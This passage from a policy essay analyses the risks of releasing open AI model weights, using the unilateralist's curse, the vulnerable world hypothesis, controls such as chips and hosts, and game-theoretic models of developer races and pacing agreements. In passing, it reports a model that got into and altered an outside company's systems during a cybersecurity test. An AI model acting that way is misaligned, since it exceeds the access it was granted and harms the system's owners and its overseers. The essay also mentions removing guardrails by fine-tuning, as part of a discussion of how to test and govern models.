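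Alexander acknowledges the main weakness, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may try one in the interval between a small danger and a very large one. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took six months, the interval would last four and a half years. An attempt in that time would be almost certain if attempts averaged one a year, but the chance would be only about 36 percent if they averaged one every ten years. Alexander replies that better tools will probably make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will attract enough attention.

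A small attack is a warning only if people know that AI contributed to it. The provider of a closed model can search its records after an attack. Someone who runs an open model on a private machine may leave no such records, and investigators could attribute a successful attack to the attacker's own skill.

Even if people understood the first disaster well, copies of the model would remain in circulation. A national ban could stop domestic developers from publishing new models, force commercial hosts to drop the old ones and make law-abiding users delete their files. It would not remove copies from criminals' own machines or bind foreign developers, and Alexander himself notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese.

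His plan therefore works if the models already released when the ban begins can do only tolerable harm. That is a reasonable expectation for most hacking, which software fixes gradually make less effective, but a riskier one for biological weapons, where defences take years. For biological weapons, governments would need to act before the release that makes large attacks possible, even if the only warning comes from tests.

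Alexander's political point is stronger. More than 230 companies and organisations signed an industry letter defending open weights in 2026, so a campaign to ban them without a visible disaster might use up much goodwill and still fail. That is a reason to choose other campaigns, but it does not affect whether an individual developer should publish a dangerous model.

### Who has to prove what

Dries Buytaert, founder of the Drupal software project, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that governments should need extraordinary evidence to block the release of an AI model. He concedes that a release is effectively irreversible and could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. But he would let a government block one only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do (its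 marginal risk), and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country.

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but he thought one would appear eventually. He would normally put duties on whoever controls each decision, as governments do with cars. Manufacturers must build safe vehicles, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Similarly, a company that connects a model to its customers' data would have to limit what the model can access.

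The arithmetic in the worked example supports his second condition, which corresponds to the rival. If others will probably publish the same capability soon, blocking one release achieves little. The first condition is harder to reconcile with option value. A 20 percent chance of harm is not clear evidence of danger, yet waiting is worth 3.2 and publishing 2.2. A government that requires clear evidence before blocking a release would allow this one, and may get that evidence only after the damage is done.

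But a government's power to block releases has its own dangers, which justify a higher standard for using it than the example implies. Officials can misjudge a risk, and large companies can press for rules that only they can afford to follow. A temporary hold needs less justification than a permanent ban, because it gives up less if the fear proves mistaken. The government could let the hold expire on a fixed date unless tests found a serious danger, and say in advance which tests would settle the matter. If no feasible test could change the decision, the hold has no option value and only postpones the release.

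Buytaert's standard of extraordinary evidence applies to governments, not to a developer deciding whether to release its own model. A modest chance of grave harm is enough reason for the developer to wait, if it uses the time to test the model and others are unlikely to publish an equally dangerous one first.

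## Why more holders leave less control over what happens

A developer that waits may learn that a capability is dangerous, but what anyone can do about it depends on how many others have the capability by then. The argument's fourth premise is that more holders make both steering a capability and coordinating harder. Steering can fail even without competition or any need for an agreement, because each additional holder may do harm on purpose, by accident or through an honest mistake.

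### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance each year of using a capability disastrously, and the holders act independently. The chance that one holder avoids disaster is 0.99, and the chance that n holders all avoid it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is therefore

1 − 0.99^n

If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9 percent with 5 holders, 18 percent with 20 and 63 percent with 100. Over ten years, the chance is about 40 percent with 5 holders, and a disaster is almost certain with 100. To bring the yearly risk from 100 holders down to 4.9 percent, a government would have to cut each holder's risk to a twentieth of its original level.

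The 1 percent figure is invented, and real holders are neither independent nor equal. Many companies build on the same few open models, so a flaw in one model could affect all the companies that use it at once. In the extreme case, where all 100 holders always go wrong together, the chance of any disaster in a given year stays at 1 percent, but 100 disasters happen at once. If half of each holder's risk comes from a shared cause and half from its own conduct, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 percent. Correlation makes disasters rarer but larger, which is better if a single disaster would be ruinous but worse if society could recover from one and not from many together.

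Unequal abilities can make the number of holders almost irrelevant. Suppose only 5 of the 100 have the skill and computing power to do great harm, each with a 1 percent chance, while the other 95 have a chance of 0.01 percent each. The total risk is 5.8 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the five alone. Unequal intentions can make a single additional holder matter a great deal. If 99 careful holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, their combined risk is 9.4 percent. One more holder with a 20 percent chance raises it to 28 percent. A company can try to turn that person away if it sells access to its model, but not if it publishes the weights.

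The same arithmetic applies to safety measures. If each holder is 99 percent likely to install an urgent fix, the chance that all of them do is 95 percent for 5 holders and 37 percent for 100. Getting 99 of 100 holders to comply is nearly as good as getting all 100 when the harm grows with the amount of use, as with fraud, but a single refusal may be enough for a harm that one holder can cause alone.

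### The unilateralist's curse

The more holders a powerful AI has, the more likely one of them is to take a harmful step, even if all of them are careful and mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on an independent judgement of whether it would do good. If the step would do harm, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its benefits enough to take it.

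In their model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each holder estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that at least one of n holders takes a harmful step is

1 − F(−V)^n

Suppose the step is harmful by one unit and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. A single holder then takes the step 16 percent of the time, and at least one of five takes it 58 percent of the time. If the step is harmful by two units, a single holder takes it 2.3 percent of the time, but at least one of a hundred takes it 90 percent of the time.

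These holders are unbiased, since their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it, and the holder with the highest estimate decides what happens. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

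Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. It is still debatable whether they were wrong to do so, but the four governments' restraint could not stop a fifth party that judged differently.

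Publishing an AI model's weights fits this pattern, because any holder can do it and one release is enough. Everyone with a copy can then act alone, for example by removing the guardrails and sharing the result. The mathematical model may overstate the curse for AI developers, who read the same research and run similar tests, and so may make similar errors. If five developers all made the same error, the chance of a release would fall back to 16 percent. But the mathematical model also leaves out any benefit to the developer from acting. If commercial interest raised every estimate by half a unit, a single developer would take the harmful step 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84 percent of the time.

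### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This can fail if people still disagree afterwards, or if the evidence is itself dangerous. For example, a developer's explanation of exactly why a model could help weapon-makers could give them useful information.

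Holders can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A holder's decision to act matters only if all the others have held back, and their restraint is evidence that the step is a bad idea. In one version of the model, in which good and bad steps are equally common, four holders do best if each acts only when it estimates the step's value at more than one unit, instead of more than zero. To make this correction, a holder must know roughly how many others there are, and nobody knows that for a published AI model. The three philosophers also doubt that most people could do the calculation in practice.

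The remaining remedy is for holders to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow the law, take a vote or name one person to choose. The table compares such rules for five holders, assuming the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance of taking a step that is harmful by one unit | Chance of taking a step that is useful by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
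| One chosen holder decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Pool the estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as pooling all the estimates. Requiring everyone's consent prevents almost all harmful steps but also blocks useful ones 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues see this reverse form of the curse in the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council. Giving every developer or government a veto over releases would therefore be a poor rule if many releases are beneficial.

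The result of a vote also depends on who may take part. Organisations that thought a capability too dangerous may never have built it, so a vote among its holders would favour those who supported it from the start.

Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. National laws can impose similar restraint on companies, but the same problem then arises between countries, because people anywhere can download weights released in the most permissive one.

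The main objection to the proposal is that progress often comes from people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. They add that defiance may have done good in the past because scholars were too deferential, whereas scientists now win prizes for being first. The objection is strongest where a maverick's mistake does limited damage that others can repair, which is not true of releasing dangerous weights.

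### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might be so destructive that no society could survive if they were widely held. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

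Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If bombs had been that easy to make, even a tiny share of people with ill intent would have been enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

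The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved. People and states also have widely varying motives. Many follow their own interest, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

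Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table considers whether limiting the number of holders would help.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Effect of having fewer holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Large |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong reason to cause devastating harm | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Limited, since two rivals are enough |
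| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight harm, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Large only if very few remain |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Small, since the first user may trigger it |

The premise that more holders leave less control is therefore strongest for Type 1 vulnerabilities, where the danger comes from the number of people able to do harm. Restricting a capability to two rival governments would do little about Type 2a vulnerabilities, and Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create one.

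He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal urge people to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind claims of catastrophe, in the same spirit as the Breakthrough Institute's long-standing argument against technological alarm. In their experience, new risks usually look much like old ones, and less sweeping measures are enough. That is a sensible starting point, but experience with technologies that were hard to misuse is a poor guide to one that is easy to misuse.

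### Bostrom's remedies and the danger of oppression

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, one of which is to restrict technological development. He rejects stopping it altogether, which would mean ending invention almost everywhere, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Another way is to change what people want, but this does little against Type 1 because nobody knows how few destructive people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

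He thinks only the other two offer general protection: extremely effective policing to stop crimes before they happen, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. At about 140 dollars per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

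He also argues that governments may need to build some of this before they know of a specific danger. A surveillance system would take years to set up, but a scientific paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings could create the danger within days. Governments could build the system early and keep it on standby.

Such powers could be used to oppress people. Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use them to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could use them to force everyone to conform, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers. A system kept on standby carries a similar risk, because a later government could switch it on for other purposes. Better policing at home also does not restrain the states themselves, so it could make conflict between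 them worse.

Some of his more limited proposals would not require watching everybody. For example, a government could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Scientists would still get their DNA, and inspectors would need to watch only the companies. Selling access to a closed AI model works in a similar way.

### Why early diffusion may lead to more invasive enforcement

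The DNA example suggests that people who dislike surveillance have a reason to oppose the early spread of dangerous capabilities. If five companies hold such a capability, a government can inspect all five. If a hundred thousand people have copies, the government can prevent misuse only by searching private computers or monitoring what people buy and do. On this argument, releasing the capability early makes any later attempt at control more intrusive and possibly less effective.

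The weakness of the argument is that a capability may not stay with five companies for long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that falling training costs make it less practical to monitor the data centres where developers train models. They expect that maintaining the restrictions would take "increasingly draconian measures".

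Both arguments imply that control will become more intrusive as a capability gets cheaper. Publishing a model early makes this happen sooner, because it gives the capability to people who could not have trained the model themselves. Withholding the model delays the choice between surveillance and danger, but avoids it only if defences improve enough in the meantime.

### Which controls survive diffusion

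Most of a government's controls over a closed model depend on the developer continuing to run it. The table shows what happens to each control after the weights have spread.

| Control | While a few companies hold the weights | After the weights have spread | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a release | The government can require tests or refuse permission | It can license only later models and business uses | No, for that model |
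| Monitoring use | The provider sees every request | Hosts see their own customers' requests; nobody sees private use | Partly |
| Patching | The provider updates the model for everyone | Each holder chooses whether to update | Partly |
| Shutting down | The provider can switch the model off | Hosts can drop it, but private copies keep working | Mostly not |
| Controlling chips | Limits who can train and run large models | Still limits training and large-scale use, but hardly affects small-scale use | Partly |
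| Policing hosts | The developer and its partners are the only hosts | Hosts must obey the law where they operate | Yes, within reach of the law |
| Investigating crimes | Provider's records can help identify a user | Investigators may need the suspect's own computer | Yes, with less evidence |

The controls that work best before a model's weights are released disappear once they are public. In August 2026 the United States appeared not to be using these controls on open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review, but that it apparently excludes American and Chinese open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared that officials were about to restrict Chinese open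 models.

MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants governments to test them too. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems and altered them during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. The reported exclusion would exempt that version from a review that applied to closed models, even though Meta could withdraw a closed model but not one whose weights it had published.

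Before an open model is released, testers can fine-tune it for harmful purposes to see what it could do without its guardrails, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing the guardrails is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safety features from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them, which is a weak answer because the provider of a closed model can refuse or monitor fine-tuning.

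#### Chips and hosts

Controlling chips is the most important way to control AI without depending on its developer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also confirm that owners had taken obsolete chips out of use.

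The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, and it could shut down if moved to a forbidden country. It might also need regular digital permission to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues present these features as an addition to export controls and expect them to reduce smuggling without ending it.

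Such measures could stop a criminal group from assembling a large data centre. They would reveal much less about what a lawful owner does with a chip in a permitted country, and they would miss small models that run on ordinary computers. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call existing American export controls on chips a modest measure, but a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because people everywhere can use models only months behind the frontier.

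Hosts are easier to find than private users. MacCarthy argues that an American ban on a dangerous open model would reach Hugging Face and large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that most businesses would then avoid the model as they avoid other illegal goods. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts, so he wants cooperation with China. He would also require every developer, foreign or domestic, to follow American safety rules to sell in the United States. These measures could greatly reduce ordinary use of the model, but not use by attackers who have private copies.

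China's decisions matter particularly because many of the strongest open models come from there. The Wire China reported that on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also warned about how AI was advancing. Open releases had suited both the Chinese government and the country's AI industry until then, but the magazine suggested that limits might now be necessary. A limit imposed by Beijing would slow the supply of new open models more than a rule that binds only American companies.

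#### Investigating crimes afterwards

Governments can still punish people for what they do with a model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security research centre, calls on the British government to clarify how investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use them. The law on these powers sets out, for instance, when police may intercept messages or obtain data from a company.

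Most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models, according to RUSI. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. This record may understate the criminal use of open models, since investigators get fewer logs from private machines. But it shows that closing a model's weights does not stop criminals from using it.

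Investigation and punishment deter people who fear being caught. They do little against the few who would accept their own deaths, and they come too late if the first attack is catastrophic.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Total risk depends on the number of holders and the danger from each, so a government can try to reduce either. Nonproliferation limits the number of holders. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, prefer resilience, which reduces the harm that follows when people misuse a capability or something goes wrong.

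Hendrycks and colleagues argue for keeping powerful AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They want chips to be tracked, and they want companies to protect model weights by strictly limiting staff access and running programmes to detect disloyal insiders. They don't think companies can keep weights safe from the most capable states. They say trying would take years and drive away many foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least 10% of researchers at most American AI companies. They think publishing a model's weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it also gives the model to terrorists.

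Their main proposal for open models is that governments agree to forbid publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. Most open models would remain legal. Scientists with a legitimate need could still use a restricted model after an identity check, and the provider could withdraw access from anyone who abused it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail and create new dangers. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and wealthy organisations and states can easily afford to train them. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. A government that relied on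 keeping such models scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights or found a much cheaper way to train them.

They would instead strengthen the places where an attack does its damage. Their 2026 follow-up recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying experts to find software flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies' products. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects their view of AI but still thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because defenders must not slow down while adversaries improve their means of attack.

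Resilience also makes a release safer only if the defences are built, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that building them is difficult. Legislatures, agencies and many private organisations have to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. In 2026 the two wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and protection for safety researchers.

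They recommend that policymakers cautiously promote open releases of AI models but be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. They also concede that such releases could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. Since nobody can recall published weights, being ready to change course requires deciding before each release whether society could tolerate everyone having that model.

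Most of the measures on the two lists are compatible. A government can screen DNA orders and also forbid the publication of a few especially dangerous models. If it relied on resilience alone, its defences would have to keep improving as the capability spread. In the earlier arithmetic, defences that stopped 19 out of every 20 disastrous uses would cut the yearly risk from 100 holders from 63 percent to 4.9 percent, the same as for 5 holders without defences. If the number of holders then grew to 1,000, the risk would rise to 39 percent with the same defences.

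## Why agreements are harder to reach and keep among many developers

Developers could avoid some of these dangers by agreeing on limits, such as a slower pace of development or a common standard for releases. According to the fourth premise, these agreements become harder to reach and keep as the number of holders grows. The holders who can build powerful models matter most here, because they set the pace.

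Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the leading AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone breaks it than if everyone keeps it. Many of the companies' leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but none could slow down alone without falling behind. The dilemma is less severe when the same companies face each other repeatedly, because they can punish a company that breaks an agreement.

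### What restraint requires in a repeated game

Economists use a repeated game to explain how cartels keep prices high, and it applies equally to restraint among AI developers. Suppose n equal firms share a market worth 1 in each round. While they all hold back, each earns 1/n per round. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one round and earns 1. The others then stop holding back too, and because of competition every firm earns nothing from then on.

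Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to next round's earnings compared with this round's. Lasting restraint is then worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))

to each firm, and breaking the agreement is worth 1. Restraint therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The required weight is 0.5 for 2 firms, 0.8 for 5 and 0.95 for 20. In a larger group, each firm has a smaller share of the market to lose by breaking the agreement, but it can still win the whole market.

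The result assumes that the firms are equal, that everyone notices a breach within one round, and that the others retaliate. It also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If they knew, no firm would hold back in that round, so none would have a reason to hold back in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start.

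Quick detection can make up for a large number of firms, because a round lasts as long as the others take to notice a breach and respond. If firms value next year's earnings at 90 percent of this year's and a response takes a year, up to 10 firms can sustain restraint. If a response takes a month, they value the next round's earnings at about 99 percent of this round's, which is enough for more than 100 firms to sustain restraint.

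But retaliation does not work against a firm that has already won. If breaking the agreement gives a firm a probability q of keeping the whole market forever, the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − q). No firm can meet it, however patient, once q reaches 1/n. That threshold is 50 percent with 2 firms, 20 percent with 5 and 5 percent with 20. A permanent win is a serious possibility in AI, where a developer whose systems speed up its own research might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

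### Verification and the size of the group

The work of checking an agreement can grow faster than the number of parties. If every party insists on checking every other, n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 parties form 3 pairs and 20 parties form 190. A single inspector trusted by all 20 would have to visit only 20 parties, but they would first have to agree on the inspector.

The economist Mancur Olson gave another reason to doubt that large groups will cooperate in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who contributes to a shared benefit bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, and that part is usually smaller in a larger group. Suppose slowing down costs a firm $1 million and brings the industry $6 million, shared equally. In a group of three, each firm gets back $2 million and would slow down even if nobody else did. In a group of twenty, each gets back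 $300,000 and waits for others to act. Olson concluded that large groups usually need compulsion, or rewards reserved for those who contribute.

Avoiding a catastrophe differs from this example because one firm's survival takes nothing away from another's, so the benefit to each firm need not shrink as others join. But each firm's restraint has less effect on the outcome when there are more developers. If one of twenty developers near the frontier holds back, another will probably take the same risk anyway.

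### A race in which disaster ends everyone's profits

The repeated game leaves out the danger that makes people want an agreement on AI. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that danger to a game between two firms. The paper starts from a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

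In the game, each firm's technology improves at a constant speed until the firm stops developing it, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development also brings a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits forever. The risk at any moment rises with the technology of the more advanced firm and disappears once both firms have stopped. They then continue to profit from what they have already built.

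At each moment, a firm weighs the risk of disaster against how fast further progress would raise its profits. Early in the race the gain is larger, so each firm continues whatever its rival does. Later the risk is larger, and each firm would prefer to stop if its rival stopped too. A firm that stopped alone would lose ground and still face the risk of disaster.

Two firms that see each other's decisions immediately can solve this problem. If one stops, it knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to risk continuing once it is the only one still developing. So neither firm goes past the point where the hazard starts to outweigh the gain from further progress.

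They may still go further than if they could commit to a joint stopping point. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm earns more when its product improves (at a rate β) and gains market share when its product improves relative to its rival's (with sensitivity γ). Firms acting together would stop when the hazard reached β, while competing firms may continue until it reaches β + γ/2. Fudenberg and Koh note that the reasoning behind this upper limit extends to more than two firms. With n equal firms, the limit in the example becomes β + γ(1 − 1/n). The table shows the results if β is 10 percent a year, γ is 40 percent, and the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent.

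| Developers | Highest hazard before all stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several acting together | 10% a year | 18% |
| Two competitors | 30% a year | 50% |
| Five competitors | 42% a year | 63% |
| Twenty competitors | 48% a year | 68% |

In this example, the harm from competition grows with the number of developers, as the premise predicts, but more than half of the increase comes from adding the second one. Keeping a capability from spreading beyond two or three rivals would therefore prevent less than half of the harm.

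### Why low trust leads to disaster and better monitoring can hurt

The firms may learn of each other's decisions only after a delay. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and the danger continues during that time. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever because neither gains by stopping first. If it is short, and some technical conditions hold, they always stop eventually, but on average they overshoot the earlier limit by an amount that approaches zero as the delay does.

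Trust matters more than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be reckless and never stop, and that its rival knows only the probability of this. Here they hold the hazard constant, at a level where two sensible firms would want to stop immediately.

If trust is low, no firm ever stops, even when both are sensible. Each thinks its rival will probably continue, so stopping would mean giving up its position without ending the danger. Because the danger never goes away, disaster is certain eventually. With more trust, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high enough, a firm is willing to stop first, and further increases in trust make two sensible firms less likely to race forever.

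Better monitoring can do harm because it makes waiting for proof less risky. If two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, each is tempted to continue until it has evidence that the other has stopped. When that evidence arrives slowly, waiting is a bad idea, because a firm may run the risk of disaster for years after its rival has stopped. When it arrives faster, waiting is less risky, so both firms wait and neither stops. A firm is better off stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only when the evidence arrives faster still.

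In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, disaster strikes after a year on average if the race continues, and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is sensible. The firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, but neither ever stops if it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years.

In the example, better monitoring can destroy an agreement only within a narrow range of trust, when each firm puts the chance that its rival is sensible between about 7 and 12 percent. Below about 5 percent, no amount of monitoring leads to a stop. These figures are low because the hazard is so extreme that even a small chance of ending it is worth a sacrifice. If the hazard is 60 percent a year instead of 100, the minimum trust needed for a stop rises from about 5 percent to 13 percent. The result is a reason to build trust along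 with monitoring, but a weak argument against monitoring.

Fudenberg and Koh's results on trust and delay apply only to two firms. A firm with more rivals would have to trust all of them, because the danger remains if even one developer is reckless. Suppose rivals decide independently, and a firm would stop only if it thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that all of them would stop too. It would need to be 50 percent sure that a single rival would stop, 84 percent sure of each of four rivals, or 96 percent sure of each of nineteen.

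### Slowing down to let safety catch up

A slowdown can be temporary. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed whenever they like, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and other preparations advance at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' maximum. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, so firms that advance exactly in step with safety face no risk.

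Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms at the safety line advance only as fast as safety work does. If one firm is ahead, it may slow down until its rival catches up, and then they continue together. The firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard beyond the safety line is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing only if it is at most (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety work as a share of full speed. The table shows these limits when α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent and the hazard is constant beyond the safety line.

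| Speed of safety work | Racing only | Either is possible | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | Below 10% a year | 10 to 20% | Above 20% |
| Nine-tenths of full speed | Below 2% a year | 2 to 4% | Above 4% |

Faster safety work makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth to stay in step with it. In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares only about profit would choose to race.

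The firms in this game count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster, so voluntary restraint is least reliable when the danger is large enough to matter to everyone else but too small to deter them. When safety work is slow, for example, a 5 percent chance of disaster each year does not make them hold back, although hardly any government would accept such a risk. Pacing also fails if safety is already too far behind, because the leader then prefers to keep racing.

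Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers have internal models that outsiders have not seen, so a firm can break an agreement and build a lead before its rival finds out. If safety advances at half speed and a new model stays hidden for six months, that lead equals three months of progress at full speed. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten it. Faster information does no harm in this game because neither firm suspects the other of being reckless.

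These results also cover only two firms, so the two papers provide little direct evidence that many developers cooperate less well than a few. They do show that limiting the number of developers to two would not be enough to prevent a disastrous race.

### How long outsiders let a coalition slow down

An agreement usually leaves someone out. Suppose a coalition is L months ahead of the best outsider and slows to a fraction s of normal speed, while the outsider continues at normal speed. The outsider gains 1 − s months of progress on the coalition each month, so the coalition stays ahead for

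L / (1 − s)

months. With a lead of four months, it can go at half speed for eight months. If the outsider learns mainly by copying the coalition's models, it will slow down too. If it slows to three-quarters of normal speed, it gains only a quarter of a month each month, and the lead lasts 16 months.

| Lead | Coalition's speed | Outsider's speed | Time until the outsider catches up | Extra time gained for safety |
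|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Stopped | Normal | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | Normal | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | Three-quarters | 16 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | Half | Normal | 24 months | 12 months |

The last column shows how much longer the coalition's work takes than it would at normal speed. If the outsider doesn't slow down, this extra time equals the coalition's lead, whether the coalition uses that lead all at once or gradually. The coalition can gain more time only by slowing the outsider or bringing it into the agreement.

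Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary, reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Measured lags between closed and open models are similar. A single company with a three-month lead could therefore gain about three months by slowing down, while all the American developers together could gain 6 to 12 months. A larger coalition gains more time because it includes the closest rivals, but it is also harder to hold together.

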